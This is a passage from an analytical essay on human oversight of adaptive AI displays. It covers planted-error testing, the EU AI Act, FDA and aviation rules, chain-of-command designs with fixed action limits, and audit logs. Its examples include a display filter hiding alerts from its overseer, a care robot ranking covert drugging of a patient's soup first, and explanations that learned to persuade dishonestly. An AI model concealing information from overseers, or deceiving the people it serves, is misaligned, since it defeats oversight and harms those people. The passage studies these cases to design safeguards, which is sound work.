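Designers should calculate a separate score for adaptive periods. Suppose operators face 100 planted errors and catch 88 of the 90 that occur while the display is in its normal state, but only 5 of the 10 that occur while it is adapting. The overall score of 93% looks like a pass, even though operators miss half the errors while the display is adapting. Some planted errors should also involve information that the display has hidden or shortened, since the adaptation is most likely to conceal those errors.

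A short test shows very little about how reliably operators catch errors. Operators who catch 75% of errors in the long run would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, they would have to catch 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. This calculation assumes that the results are independent, but several results from the same person are not. Many errors in one session would also make people more alert than usual. A sound test therefore needs a fairly large number of operators, each facing only one or two planted errors in a long stretch of normal work.

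The test result applies only to the version tested. The National Academies call for user tests before any software update that changes what the display shows or how the system behaves. For a system that learns during use, designers have to decide in advance how much its advice or display may change before someone repeats the test with planted errors.

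## What do laws and regulators require to be shown?

A designer who sets a pass mark of 90% can lower it to 80% when the display fails the test, but a regulator can take that choice away. Some regulators require an outcome, such as the operator being able to interpret the machine's output. Others list facts the supplier must disclose, or set a test the product must pass. Hardly any seem to have considered a display that changes with the person looking at it, so applying their rules to the controller's hidden alert takes some interpretation.

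### Outcomes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its rules for high-risk systems mostly describe outcomes. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the aim is for deployers, the people or organisations that use a system, to understand its outputs and use them appropriately. Article 13 also requires the supplier's instructions to cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous, the measures for human oversight, and any changes the supplier has planned in advance.

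The deployer is usually an employer, so these instructions may never reach the person at the screen. Article 14 deals with that person. In the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, suppliers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The reference page *EU AI Act human oversight* counts five things the overseer must be able to do:

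- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine without adequate checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These overlap with much of the drone supervisor's core display, such as the Stop button and the unresolved problems. They don't include the number of postponed notices, the effects of last night's update or who will act next. The better reading of Article 14 seems to be that a controller can't properly monitor a system that hides alerts without telling her. But the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives a supplier room to disagree.

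The Act's explanatory text contains the nearest thing to a protected core. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* refers to built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". A rule that the software may never hide an altitude alert would be an example. A recital helps people interpret the law but creates no duty by itself.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 13 and 14 are not yet binding. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems without changing the wording of either article. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

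Even then, the Act won't apply directly to every system discussed so far. For aircraft, cars and, since the Omnibus, machinery, it works through the rules of each sector. When the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it doesn't have to copy them. For medical devices and similar products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law is equivalent to parts of the Act's requirements and can replace them.

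The European Union also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether much product software is high-risk. Software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or automation no longer counts. The definition still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier shouldn't be able to exclude an alert filter just by describing it as user assistance that reduces clutter.

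Since February 2025, suppliers and deployers have had to attend to the AI literacy of the people who operate their systems. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so that they must only take measures to support AI literacy and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Once Article 26 applies, deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

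Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus postpones those demands without fixing them. People who think Article 14 demands too little could make the same criticism of the delay, because the wording that will apply in 2027 is as general as it was in 2024.

### Standards that would fill in the detail

European standards should make these duties more specific. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, its system is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

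The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and public comments on it closed on 7 October. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, includes the draft's contents list. It has headings on reaction time, overload, and what to do when nobody could intervene in real time. It also has one on testing for automation bias, which Article 14 does not explicitly require. If the final version requires suppliers to plant errors and count how many of them people catch, it will be much more useful than another instruction to stay alert.

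The draft sorts oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Its headings don't mention interfaces that adapt to the overseer. This omission matters most for intervention after an alert, because an adaptive filter may remove the alert that would prompt the overseer to intervene.

Guidance from regulators is also incomplete. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of the Commission's plans, lists separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, explains Article 14 in its own *Human oversight guideline*.

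### A test for clinical software

In the US, whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device may depend on what it shows the clinician. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Its purpose must also include letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

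The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this test in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version it had published on 6 January without public consultation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of consultation unusual for changes of this size.

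The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language whom the product is for, what data it needs, and how its developers built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the output should also show the relevant facts and any missing or unexpected data.

One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease, based on age and average daily steps. The clinician sees these inputs, the date of the measurement, and a summary of how the program uses the inputs. She can compare the patient's activity over time with that of similar patients. The program also shows limitations, such as days with no step count or large daily variations. This could help her notice that an apparent drop in activity occurred because the patient wasn't wearing the tracker.

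In the guidance, the FDA also warns against information overload and advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and keep further detail available. This resembles a core display with an adaptable remainder, though the FDA doesn't require the core to stay fixed. It suggests that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion.

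The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision is a device, because the clinician probably can't review the basis for its output in time. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may escape regulation, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", so developers near the boundary have to guess whether their software counts as a device.

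This seems to me the most sensible idea in any of these rules. If a person has only seconds to decide, her judgement can't be the main safeguard, however good the display, so someone has to check the machine. By the same reasoning, an air traffic controller's alert system would need outside checks no matter how clear its screen was.

But the test has two weaknesses. It depends on what the software is intended to do, so a developer could have a good case for exemption without proving that clinicians review anything. And software that passes no longer counts as a device, so the people who most need to check whether the information is enough may never do so. The FDA's examples of software that can escape regulation include sets of standard orders tailored to a "clinician preference". The FDA treats this tailoring as routine and does not ask for notice of what is left out.

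### A list of facts about the tool

US developers of certified health records software have also had to disclose a fixed list of facts about each predictive tool they supplied. The federal office for health information technology set the list in a 2024 rule called HTI-1, which required developers to give users access to 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. These included the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the developer had checked for fairness, its measured performance, and the schedule for updates.

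In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation plan called HTI-5, so designers of new products can't assume the list will remain part of US law.

An inspector can check whether all 31 facts are listed without debating what "sufficiently transparent" means. But these facts describe the tool in general, so a doctor could read all 31 and still not know that the patient's latest blood result had failed to load. The FDA's approach, which addresses missing data, is better for a particular decision, while the list is probably better for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

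### Objectives for cockpits and weapons

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to regulating human-machine teams. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, distinguishes AI that assists a person from human-AI teaming. It divides teaming into cooperation, where designers assign tasks in advance, and collaboration, where the person and the machine can reassign tasks as they work.

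The agency sets objectives that applicants must meet for each kind of system. Explanations should be clear and allow the pilot or controller to judge whether the machine's decision is appropriate. Their level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and their timing should suit the urgency. The user should be able to request more, and to customise the level of detail if the system offers that option. In collaborative systems, the machine should support a shared awareness of the situation and be able to change who does what or accept such a change.

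This at least recognises that two users may see different things, but it treats the difference mainly as a way of helping them and has no specific objective to show what an adaptation has hidden. Some other objectives need care, such as having a collaborative system detect a user's poor decisions under time pressure and argue for a better solution when it finds one. The system would have to estimate how well the user is deciding, and Li and Yin's adjusted explanations showed that a machine can learn to argue persuasively without arguing honestly.

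The concept paper is guidance for applicants, not law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work, as the sector's response to the AI Act.

US policy on weapons defines the required outcome more generally. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that this refers to broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

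The directive is more specific about the interface, which must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface that met these requirements would have helped the drone supervisor who didn't know that her system had switched to management by exception, though it would have given her less information about the campsite.

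### When the machine changes after approval

All these rules are easier to apply to a machine that stays the same. The AI Act has two provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn. One of these, Article 15(4), requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. An adaptive assistant would risk creating such a loop if it treated each approval from a tired user as a preference.

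Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a supplier shows that a system meets the rules. A change doesn't count as substantial if the supplier described it at the initial assessment. Article 43 has applied since August 2026, but it can have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply.

Suppose a diagnostic program retrains every month, and its supplier has promised that it will always detect at least 90% of cases. In a test on 100 patients with the disease, 20 of them elderly, the results before and after one retraining are:

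| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients detected | 19 of 20 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Other patients detected | 73 of 80 (91%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |
| All patients detected | 92 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

The program is still within its plan, so the supplier needs no new assessment. But a doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients, and it now misses six of their cases for every one it used to miss. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the planned changes, so her hospital would know that the program is retrained monthly, but not necessarily what happened in March. A better plan would set a limit for each important group of patients and require that doctors be told whenever performance in one of them changed by more than a few points.

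The FDA has a similar procedure for software that remains a medical device. In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. In its 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

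This procedure focuses more on the user. The FDA recommends that the protocol explain how the manufacturer will tell users about an update, including differences in performance and known problems it fixes. The plan should also distinguish changes that are the same on every device from local ones that vary by hospital or patient. This distinction leaves out changes that vary by clinician, such as a display that shows one doctor less information than another.

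The rules for weapons and aviation are more cautious. If machine learning changes how a US autonomous weapon operates, Directive 3000.09 calls for further testing of the weapon's safety features and its ability to work as intended. EASA's concept paper avoids the problem by covering only models that developers freeze before approval. But a frozen model can still adapt constantly, as the Toulouse display did.

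The AI Act also has a gap for older systems. Under the Omnibus, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start to apply can keep selling units of the same type and model without following those rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Suppliers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but there is no end date for everyone else. The exemption gives a supplier some reason not to redesign a poor display, because a significant redesign would make all the duties apply at once. It is also unclear whether a system that has learned for three years still has the design it had when the supplier first sold it.

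### When the machine measures the operator

The AI Act also limits what an adaptive system may infer about its operator. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Omnibus did not change this ban. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, a term that is probably broad enough to include EEG readings.

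The Act's recitals classify pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and mention systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An airline may therefore monitor pilots for sleepiness, but generally not for sadness. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the safety exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work.

Mental workload is harder to classify because it isn't among the emotions the recitals list, such as anger and excitement, and isn't obviously a physical state like fatigue. The same EEG signals can reflect workload, drowsiness or stress, so a product's legality might depend on how its supplier labels the reading. Vogl's idea of predicting a missed radio call without naming any mental state may avoid the ban more easily. The Madnis' proposal to track the operator's emotional state would need a convincing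 safety reason.

The Act's employment provisions may matter more for adaptive automation. Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. A planner that takes aircraft away from an air traffic controller because it estimates that she is working slowly that day seems to fit. From December 2027, her employer would have to tell her and her representatives before introducing such a system. This protects her as an employee, but she wouldn't learn from that general notice which aircraft the system had just taken from her.

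Where emotion recognition is lawful, people exposed to it must be told that it is in use. The European Commission explains that this duty, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026.

Cars are the only machines that EU law requires to monitor their operators. Since July 2024, every new car has needed a system that warns a drowsy or inattentive driver, and since July 2026 it has also needed one that detects distraction. At 50 km/h or more, the distraction system must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds. In that time, a car travels about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h.

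UN Regulation No. 171 applies to cars that can steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible. If the driver looks away from the road for more than about five seconds, the car must warn them and make the warnings more insistent if they don't respond.

These rules require systems that tell drivers something about themselves, which the rules for decision aids rarely do. Drivers can easily notice a warning and dispute it, since they usually know where they were looking. The limits are the same for everyone, so drivers can learn what to expect. But EU law requires the drowsiness and distraction systems to delete their data immediately and keep it from third parties, which protects drivers' privacy but leaves investigators with less evidence.

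### Does human oversight excuse weak systems?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably carry out the oversight these policies require, so the policies provide little real protection. He also argued that because the policies appear to protect people, they help governments justify algorithms they should not be using, and shift responsibility from agencies and suppliers to front-line workers.

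Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that case before the agency could adopt the system. People could still take part in decisions, but the agency could not rely on their presence as evidence of safety.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes Article 14 for relying on oversight without evidence that it works. An earlier paper, *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), found that the original draft gave little attention to what overseers were supposed to do. The final Act partly addresses that criticism by listing five abilities for overseers and setting duties on their training and authority.

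Defenders of the Act can also reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. Article 14 particularly addresses risks that remain after suppliers have met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Under the US test for clinical software, by contrast, a clinician's chance to review a recommendation helps exclude the software from regulation. Green's second objection therefore seems stronger against the US rule than against the European one.

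The experiments on approving AI agents' actions support Green's first objection well. But the objection is too general, because people in those experiments approved fewer unsafe actions when they had better information. His examples come from government decisions, where the overseer may have a large caseload and little feedback. How well a person oversees a machine depends on the task, the display and the time available, so it is wrong to assume either that oversight works or that it never does.

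Legal duties to support human oversight also have some value even when that oversight is imperfect. An employer who must give the operator authority to override a system can't easily punish her for using it. A supplier who must provide a way to stop the system can't leave it out to save money. If a country dropped these duties because people are poor overseers, operators would lose protections and might still take the blame.

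The best answer to Green would be to adopt his demand for evidence. A supplier that relies on people to check its machine should have to show how often they catch the machine's mistakes, including while the display is adapting. The draft European standard's heading on automation-bias testing is a step toward such a requirement.

### Who has to be told what

The table compares the main rules on the points that matter for a changing display.

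| Rule | Who must be informed | Of what | When | Does it address an interface that changes for each user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Purpose, accuracy, risks, oversight measures, planned changes | With the product, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the supplier lists it as a planned change |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Enough to understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop it | During use, from the same dates | Not explicitly |
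| AI Act, Article 50 | People exposed to emotion recognition | That the system is in operation | By first exposure, since August 2026 | No |
| FDA decision-support test | The clinician | Inputs, methods, validation, missing data | In time to review the recommendation | Mentions tailored order sets, without requiring disclosure |
| FDA change plans | The FDA, then users | Planned changes and tests, then differences in performance | Before authorisation, then at each update | Covers differences between sites and patients |
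| US source attributes | Users of certified health records | 31 facts about a predictive tool | When they look them up (removal proposed in December 2025) | No |
| EASA concept paper | The pilot or controller | Explanations, the shared situation, task allocation | At a time that suits the urgency | Partly, through adjustable detail and changing tasks |
| EU driver monitoring | The driver | The driver's own drowsiness or distraction | When the system detects it | No, the limits are the same for everyone |
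| US Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's operator | System status and how to switch functions on and off | During use | No |

None of these rules specifically requires a line like "2 notices postponed: 1 ground, 1 maintenance". Regulators could add such a requirement without a new kind of law. The European oversight standard, which is still a draft, could require any system that hides or delays information to display how much it is holding back and of what kind.

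## How can each action be traced to a person?

A line such as "2 notices postponed: 1 ground, 1 maintenance" shows an operator that the machine has held back two notices. After an accident, an inquiry must also find out who allowed the machine to do that. In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie wants engineers to settle this in the design by giving every part of the machine a place in a chain of command and a limit on what it may do there.

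### A chain of command that includes machines

Gillespie adapts an existing scheme called 4D/RCS, which engineers devised for military command structures, from high command down to the moving parts of a vehicle. A team has five levels:

1. The human team leader sets goals, priorities and criteria for success.
2. The interface turns these into instructions, monitors the leader's workload and presents problems that the machine can't resolve.
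3. The task manager divides resources among the tasks.
4. Task nodes manage one task each.
5. Resources, such as motors, sensors, software and sometimes people, do the work.

Each unit, or node, takes orders from only one node on the level above. Information can pass from any level to all the levels above it, but orders must go down the chain. Investigators who want to know why a motor moved can therefore trace the order up to the person who gave it or to a limit that somebody set.

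The task manager has no authority over the leader's own work. If the leader seems overloaded, the task manager may suggest a lighter load but not impose one. A planner would break this rule if it passed some of a controller's aircraft to a sequencing tool without asking her.

A strict hierarchy has a drawback. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) contrasts this "vertical" cooperation with a horizontal kind, in which people and machines share a task as equals and can catch each other's errors. But when equals divide a job between themselves, it may be hard to establish afterwards who agreed to what. Gillespie sees a similar problem if task nodes swap resources directly, because the task manager may not know about it.

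### How a node decides

Every node, human or machine, goes through much the same steps. It receives a task from above and checks that the task is within its authority. It updates its world model, which is its picture of the current situation, by interpreting readings from its sensors and reports from the level below. It then uses this model to predict the results of several possible plans. A component called the value judgement ranks those plans against the criteria for success.

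The last component, the behaviour generator, compares the highest-ranked plan with the node's authorised power, the set of actions the node may take without referring to the level above. If the plan falls within that set, the node acts and sends instructions down the chain. If not, it checks the next plan. If no plan passes, the node carries out a fail-safe action and informs the node above, which goes through the same steps with wider authority and more information. A problem that no machine can resolve eventually reaches the leader.

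Any action outside the authorised power is forbidden, even if nobody thought to forbid it. This rule suits learning systems because designers can't list in advance every strange action they might propose.

### The part that may not learn

Gillespie would allow machine learning in every part of a node except the behaviour generator, the component that releases the action. Learning components may predict consequences, suggest a plan or help to rank the options, but the behaviour generator has to treat the same input the same way every time so that testers can check it against its limits and rely on the result. If it kept learning, it could pass the test and later release a forbidden action. Designers may use AI to build tools for this final check, provided that the tools don't change after installation.

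So the leader can know the limits on what a learning component can do without understanding how it reached its suggestion. But a suggestion within those limits can still be poor. For example, a planner allowed to choose among three safe routes may learn to choose the slowest.

Gillespie also wants each learning process to stay inside one node, based on earlier work on robots that crossed rough ground. If a process spanned several nodes, it would be harder to say whose limits applied to it.

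### A robot and a refused tablet

One of Gillespie's examples is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. A health-care provider leases out the robot and maintains it, and the elderly person is the team leader. When the robot offers a medicine, the person has a legal right to refuse it. If they refuse, the interface sends the lower levels an instruction to offer it again in five minutes. Several refusals trigger an alert to someone outside the home, because the situation then needs a medical judgement.

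Suppose a man refuses his evening tablet. The robot considers four options: offer it again in five minutes, crush it into his soup, skip the dose, or call a nurse. The component that ranks the options has learned that he always finishes his soup, so it ranks crushing the tablet first. The behaviour generator rejects this option because the robot may only offer medicine openly. Offering the tablet again is within the robot's limits, so the robot waits five minutes.

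The machine may offer the tablet only three times. If the man refuses each time, it has to refer the decision, because it has no authority to skip a dose. But the man himself is at the top of this chain of command. He has already given his answer, and he may not be able to judge whether missing the tablet is dangerous. The machine therefore needs a way to refer the decision to a professional outside the chain, in this case the nurse.

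If he falls ill that night, an inquiry can find out who set the limit at three refusals, whether the alert went out, and which nurse received it, without working out how the robot learned about the soup. The provider should still want to know how the robot learned this.

### Where the limits can fail

Gillespie works through such cases on paper, so there are no trial results to show how well the design performs. Gillespie acknowledges that the design moves the burden of safety to whoever specifies what each node must refer, who has to foresee the situations that matter. For example, someone who carefully sets a limit on refusals may not think of a man who accepts every tablet and hides it under a cushion.

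A node may temporarily alter the limits on the node below it, and the leader can tighten the limits on a node she distrusts. Investigators therefore need to know which limits applied at the time and who or what had set them.

Authorised power also defines a node's permissions better than its duties. A robot that never includes calling the nurse among its options stays within its limits. The air traffic controller's filter might also have stayed within its limits when it hid an alert, if its designers had classed that as tidying the screen. The limits should therefore treat hiding information as an action and include some duties, such as always showing altitude alerts.

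Limits for low-level nodes, such as a maximum force for the robot's gripper, are fairly easy to write. At higher levels, the check is whether an action is reasonable, which Gillespie points out is a social and legal term, not an engineering one. For instance, whether the robot should phone the man's daughter depends on his wishes, his relationship with her and how ill he is. A learning component might judge this better than a fixed rule, but it would make the safeguard unpredictable too. Gillespie wants lawyers, social scientists and engineers to work out fixed limits together. Until they do, the robot has to refer such questions to a person.

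The referrals can overload that person. If ten task nodes each referred three problems an hour, and each problem took the leader two minutes, she would spend the whole hour on them. If the task manager and the interface could each resolve half of the problems that reached them, she would get seven or eight an hour, which would take about 15 minutes. The machine would then settle three-quarters of the problems under limits that other people had set.

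*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers letting a machine ask for approval more often when a person's trust is low and less often when it is high. It also warns that people need to be able to predict when the system will involve them. Tying approval requests to trust seems bad for accountability, because an operator who trusted the machine too much would have fewer chances to discover that their trust was misplaced.

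The final check also depends on the node's model of the world. *Architectural Framework for Exploring Adaptive Human-Machine Teaming Options in Simulated Dynamic Environments* recounts how, in October 2018, an automatic system on a Lion Air Boeing 737 received incorrect sensor readings and forced the nose down more than two dozen times in 11 minutes. All 189 people on board died. Given those readings, a check on whether lowering the nose was reasonable would probably have allowed it every time. A limit on how often the system could lower the nose before handing the decision to the pilots would not have depended on the readings. Limits of this kind are probably the strongest, because they hold even when the system's predictions are wrong.

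Finally, actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a company where one AI agent may read confidential documents about a deal and another may send messages to a trading desk. Both agents stay within their limits, but inside information might still pass from the first to the second. In Gillespie's design, a node above both agents would have to check for this.

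### The record an inquiry needs

A chain of command is of little use to an inquiry unless someone has recorded what passed along it. Janssen starts from a basic log, which records that an action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. Such a log can't show whether a person could have intervened, because it doesn't record whether she had the authority and enough time. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't add those facts. Janssen argues this from logic and plans to test it by giving three panels of experts different records of the same cases, but has not reported any results.

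For the hidden alert, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed and withheld | Altitude alert raised at 10:42:00 and hidden; no sign of this on screen | Could she have known? |
| The estimate of the operator | Workload index 62, threshold 60 | Why did the filter switch on? |
| Software version and personal settings | Filter version 4.2, with her settings from 09:00 | Would it do the same again? |
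| Who held authority | Filter may hide "non-critical" alerts (limit set by head of display safety, 3 March); controller may switch it off | Who allowed this, and who could have stopped it? |
| Time available | Near miss at 10:44:00; last chance to prevent it at 10:43:05 | Could she have acted in time? |

The last row is based on an assumed 15 seconds for her to give an instruction by radio and 40 seconds for the aircraft to respond. Suppose her workload had fallen and the filter had released the alert at 10:43:20, 40 seconds before the near miss. The alert would have been 15 seconds too late to be of use, but a basic log would show it on her screen with no response from her, which would look like negligence.

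The personal settings matter because investigators may try to recreate the screen by running the software again. If the system has since raised her threshold from 60 to 65, an index of 62 would no longer switch on the filter, so the recreated screen would show the alert. Investigators might then conclude that she had ignored it. *Physiological World Models for Human State Transitions* (2026), which covers models that predict how a person's body will respond to events, recommends tracking versions, being able to restore earlier ones, and validating changes to an individual's calibration separately from changes to the model. A system that learns during use would have to save its state often enough for investigators to recover its state at 10:42.

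*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a design in which each act by an AI agent carries the identity of a responsible human, and irreversible acts go to a human for approval. According to the book, experiments are still needed to show whether such a system stays under control. Attaching a name makes an action quick to trace, but it can also produce what Elish calls a moral crumple zone if the person knew nothing about the action. The record should therefore also show what that person decided, such as a limit they set or a plan they approved.

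*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that ordinary logs cover inputs, outputs, errors and software versions but largely omit people's role. It proposes recording when authority changes hands, when someone exercises oversight, and who owns the final decision.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. This requirement should cover a filter that has gradually learned to hide more alerts, at least if the change counts as substantial.

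But the article specifies what the logs must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the period of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other uses, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the Act doesn't prescribe an architecture, so a supplier could adopt Gillespie's design but doesn't have to.

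The logging duties start on the same dates as the Act's other duties for high-risk systems. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log is a separate duty from making human oversight possible, so a supplier can't satisfy one by doing the other. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding compliance gaps, gives six months as the minimum retention period for logs. It also counts a log as deficient if it lacks the operator's identity or a link to the system version.

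Identifying the operator can be hard even when an AI system's actions are logged. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed logging software partly to comply with Article 12. The logs let its developers trace what the AI had done, but they identified only the customer organisation, not the individual overseeing the system. To identify individuals, the company would have to change how people log in, which might create data-protection problems.

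The man with the care robot would have no logging duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Any logging duties would fall on companies such as the robot's supplier.

Aviation rules are more specific about recording what was on the screen. *Annex 6, Part I*, a set of standards from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, requires large aircraft to record what the electronic displays showed the crew and which switches the crew used. Investigators must be able to match this recording with the cockpit audio. ICAO's *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings (Doc 10101)* reports that such recordings have helped investigators find causes of some accidents.

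This is the closest existing rule to the first row of the table, but it applies only to aircraft whose makers applied for design approval in January 2023 or later. An airline can therefore buy a new aircraft of an older design without such a recorder. A recording of the screen also can't show what the software withheld, or whether anyone looked at the screen. On the Asiana flight, a recording would have confirmed that the display marked the change to HOLD, but not that the pilots missed it.

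The display recording has to cover only the last two hours. That would include the hidden alert but not the weeks in which the conflict detector learned to grade such alerts as routine. The six months for which the AI Act requires logs to be kept would probably be long enough to cover that learning, if the logs recorded it. An adaptive cockpit therefore needs both the display recording and a longer-term log of what the system learned.

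New UN rules for automated vehicles also require a system that stores safety-relevant data for oversight, as UN News (2026) reported in June. An April proposal would make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Those images may show a pedestrian stepping into the road, but they would not show that the car simplified its display half a minute earlier. Another part of the record would have to cover that.

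### When the record is about the operator

A record that explains why an adaptive system acted has to include what the system estimated about the person. A controller's brain activity, eye movements and reaction times could then become evidence against her. The care robot raises the same problem in a private home, because Gillespie expects it to monitor the man's heartbeat and movements and to recognise emotion in his voice.

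The estimate, an index of 62, explains why the filter switched on, but false alarms are so common that it is poor evidence that she was overloaded. An inquiry should look for other evidence of her condition.

Pilots have argued about recordings for years. The FAA's *25 hour cockpit voice recorder cvr requirement new aircraft production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, extended the required length of voice recordings on new aircraft from 2 hours to 25, partly because aircraft had kept flying after an incident and recorded over the evidence. Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy concerns. Some feared leaks or disciplinary action, and others thought crews would talk less openly, which could cause accidents.

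The FAA replied that the law already bars it from using these recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences. It also said that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the recorder has been returned. The legal protection the FAA described therefore doesn't cover employers, whom many pilots probably worry about most, since an employer can end a pilot's career even if the regulator does nothing.

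ICAO's standards require states to limit the use of cockpit voice recordings to accident and incident investigation, with three exceptions. An airline's safety programme may use relevant parts of a transcript with names removed, a criminal court may seek a recording in a case unrelated to an accident or incident investigation, and technicians may use recordings to inspect the recorder. The limits on flight data are looser and allow airlines to use it for maintenance and routine analysis of their flights.

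These protections depend on the type of recorder, and neither list mentions brain signals or workload scores. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues in *Protection of all cockpit recordings* that accident-investigation protections should instead cover any recording made in the cockpit, however it is produced. This would include an operator model's data, and it seems the right approach for equipment that nobody had in mind when the rules were written.

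Outside aviation, the limits are less settled. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Conversations in Human-Machine Teams* asks whether a machine teammate's recording of someone complaining about a superior could support a charge of insubordination. People who expect this will be careful what they say near the machine, and may try to hide signs of tiredness from it. That would make the operator model less accurate, so protecting the data also helps the system work.

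The system could handle raw signals as a voice recorder does, continually overwriting them and preserving them only after an incident. This would be a compromise between keeping everything and the immediate deletion that EU law requires for driver monitoring. The system would keep the index, the threshold and the resulting change to the display for longer. Only investigators and the operator would have access to the preserved signals.

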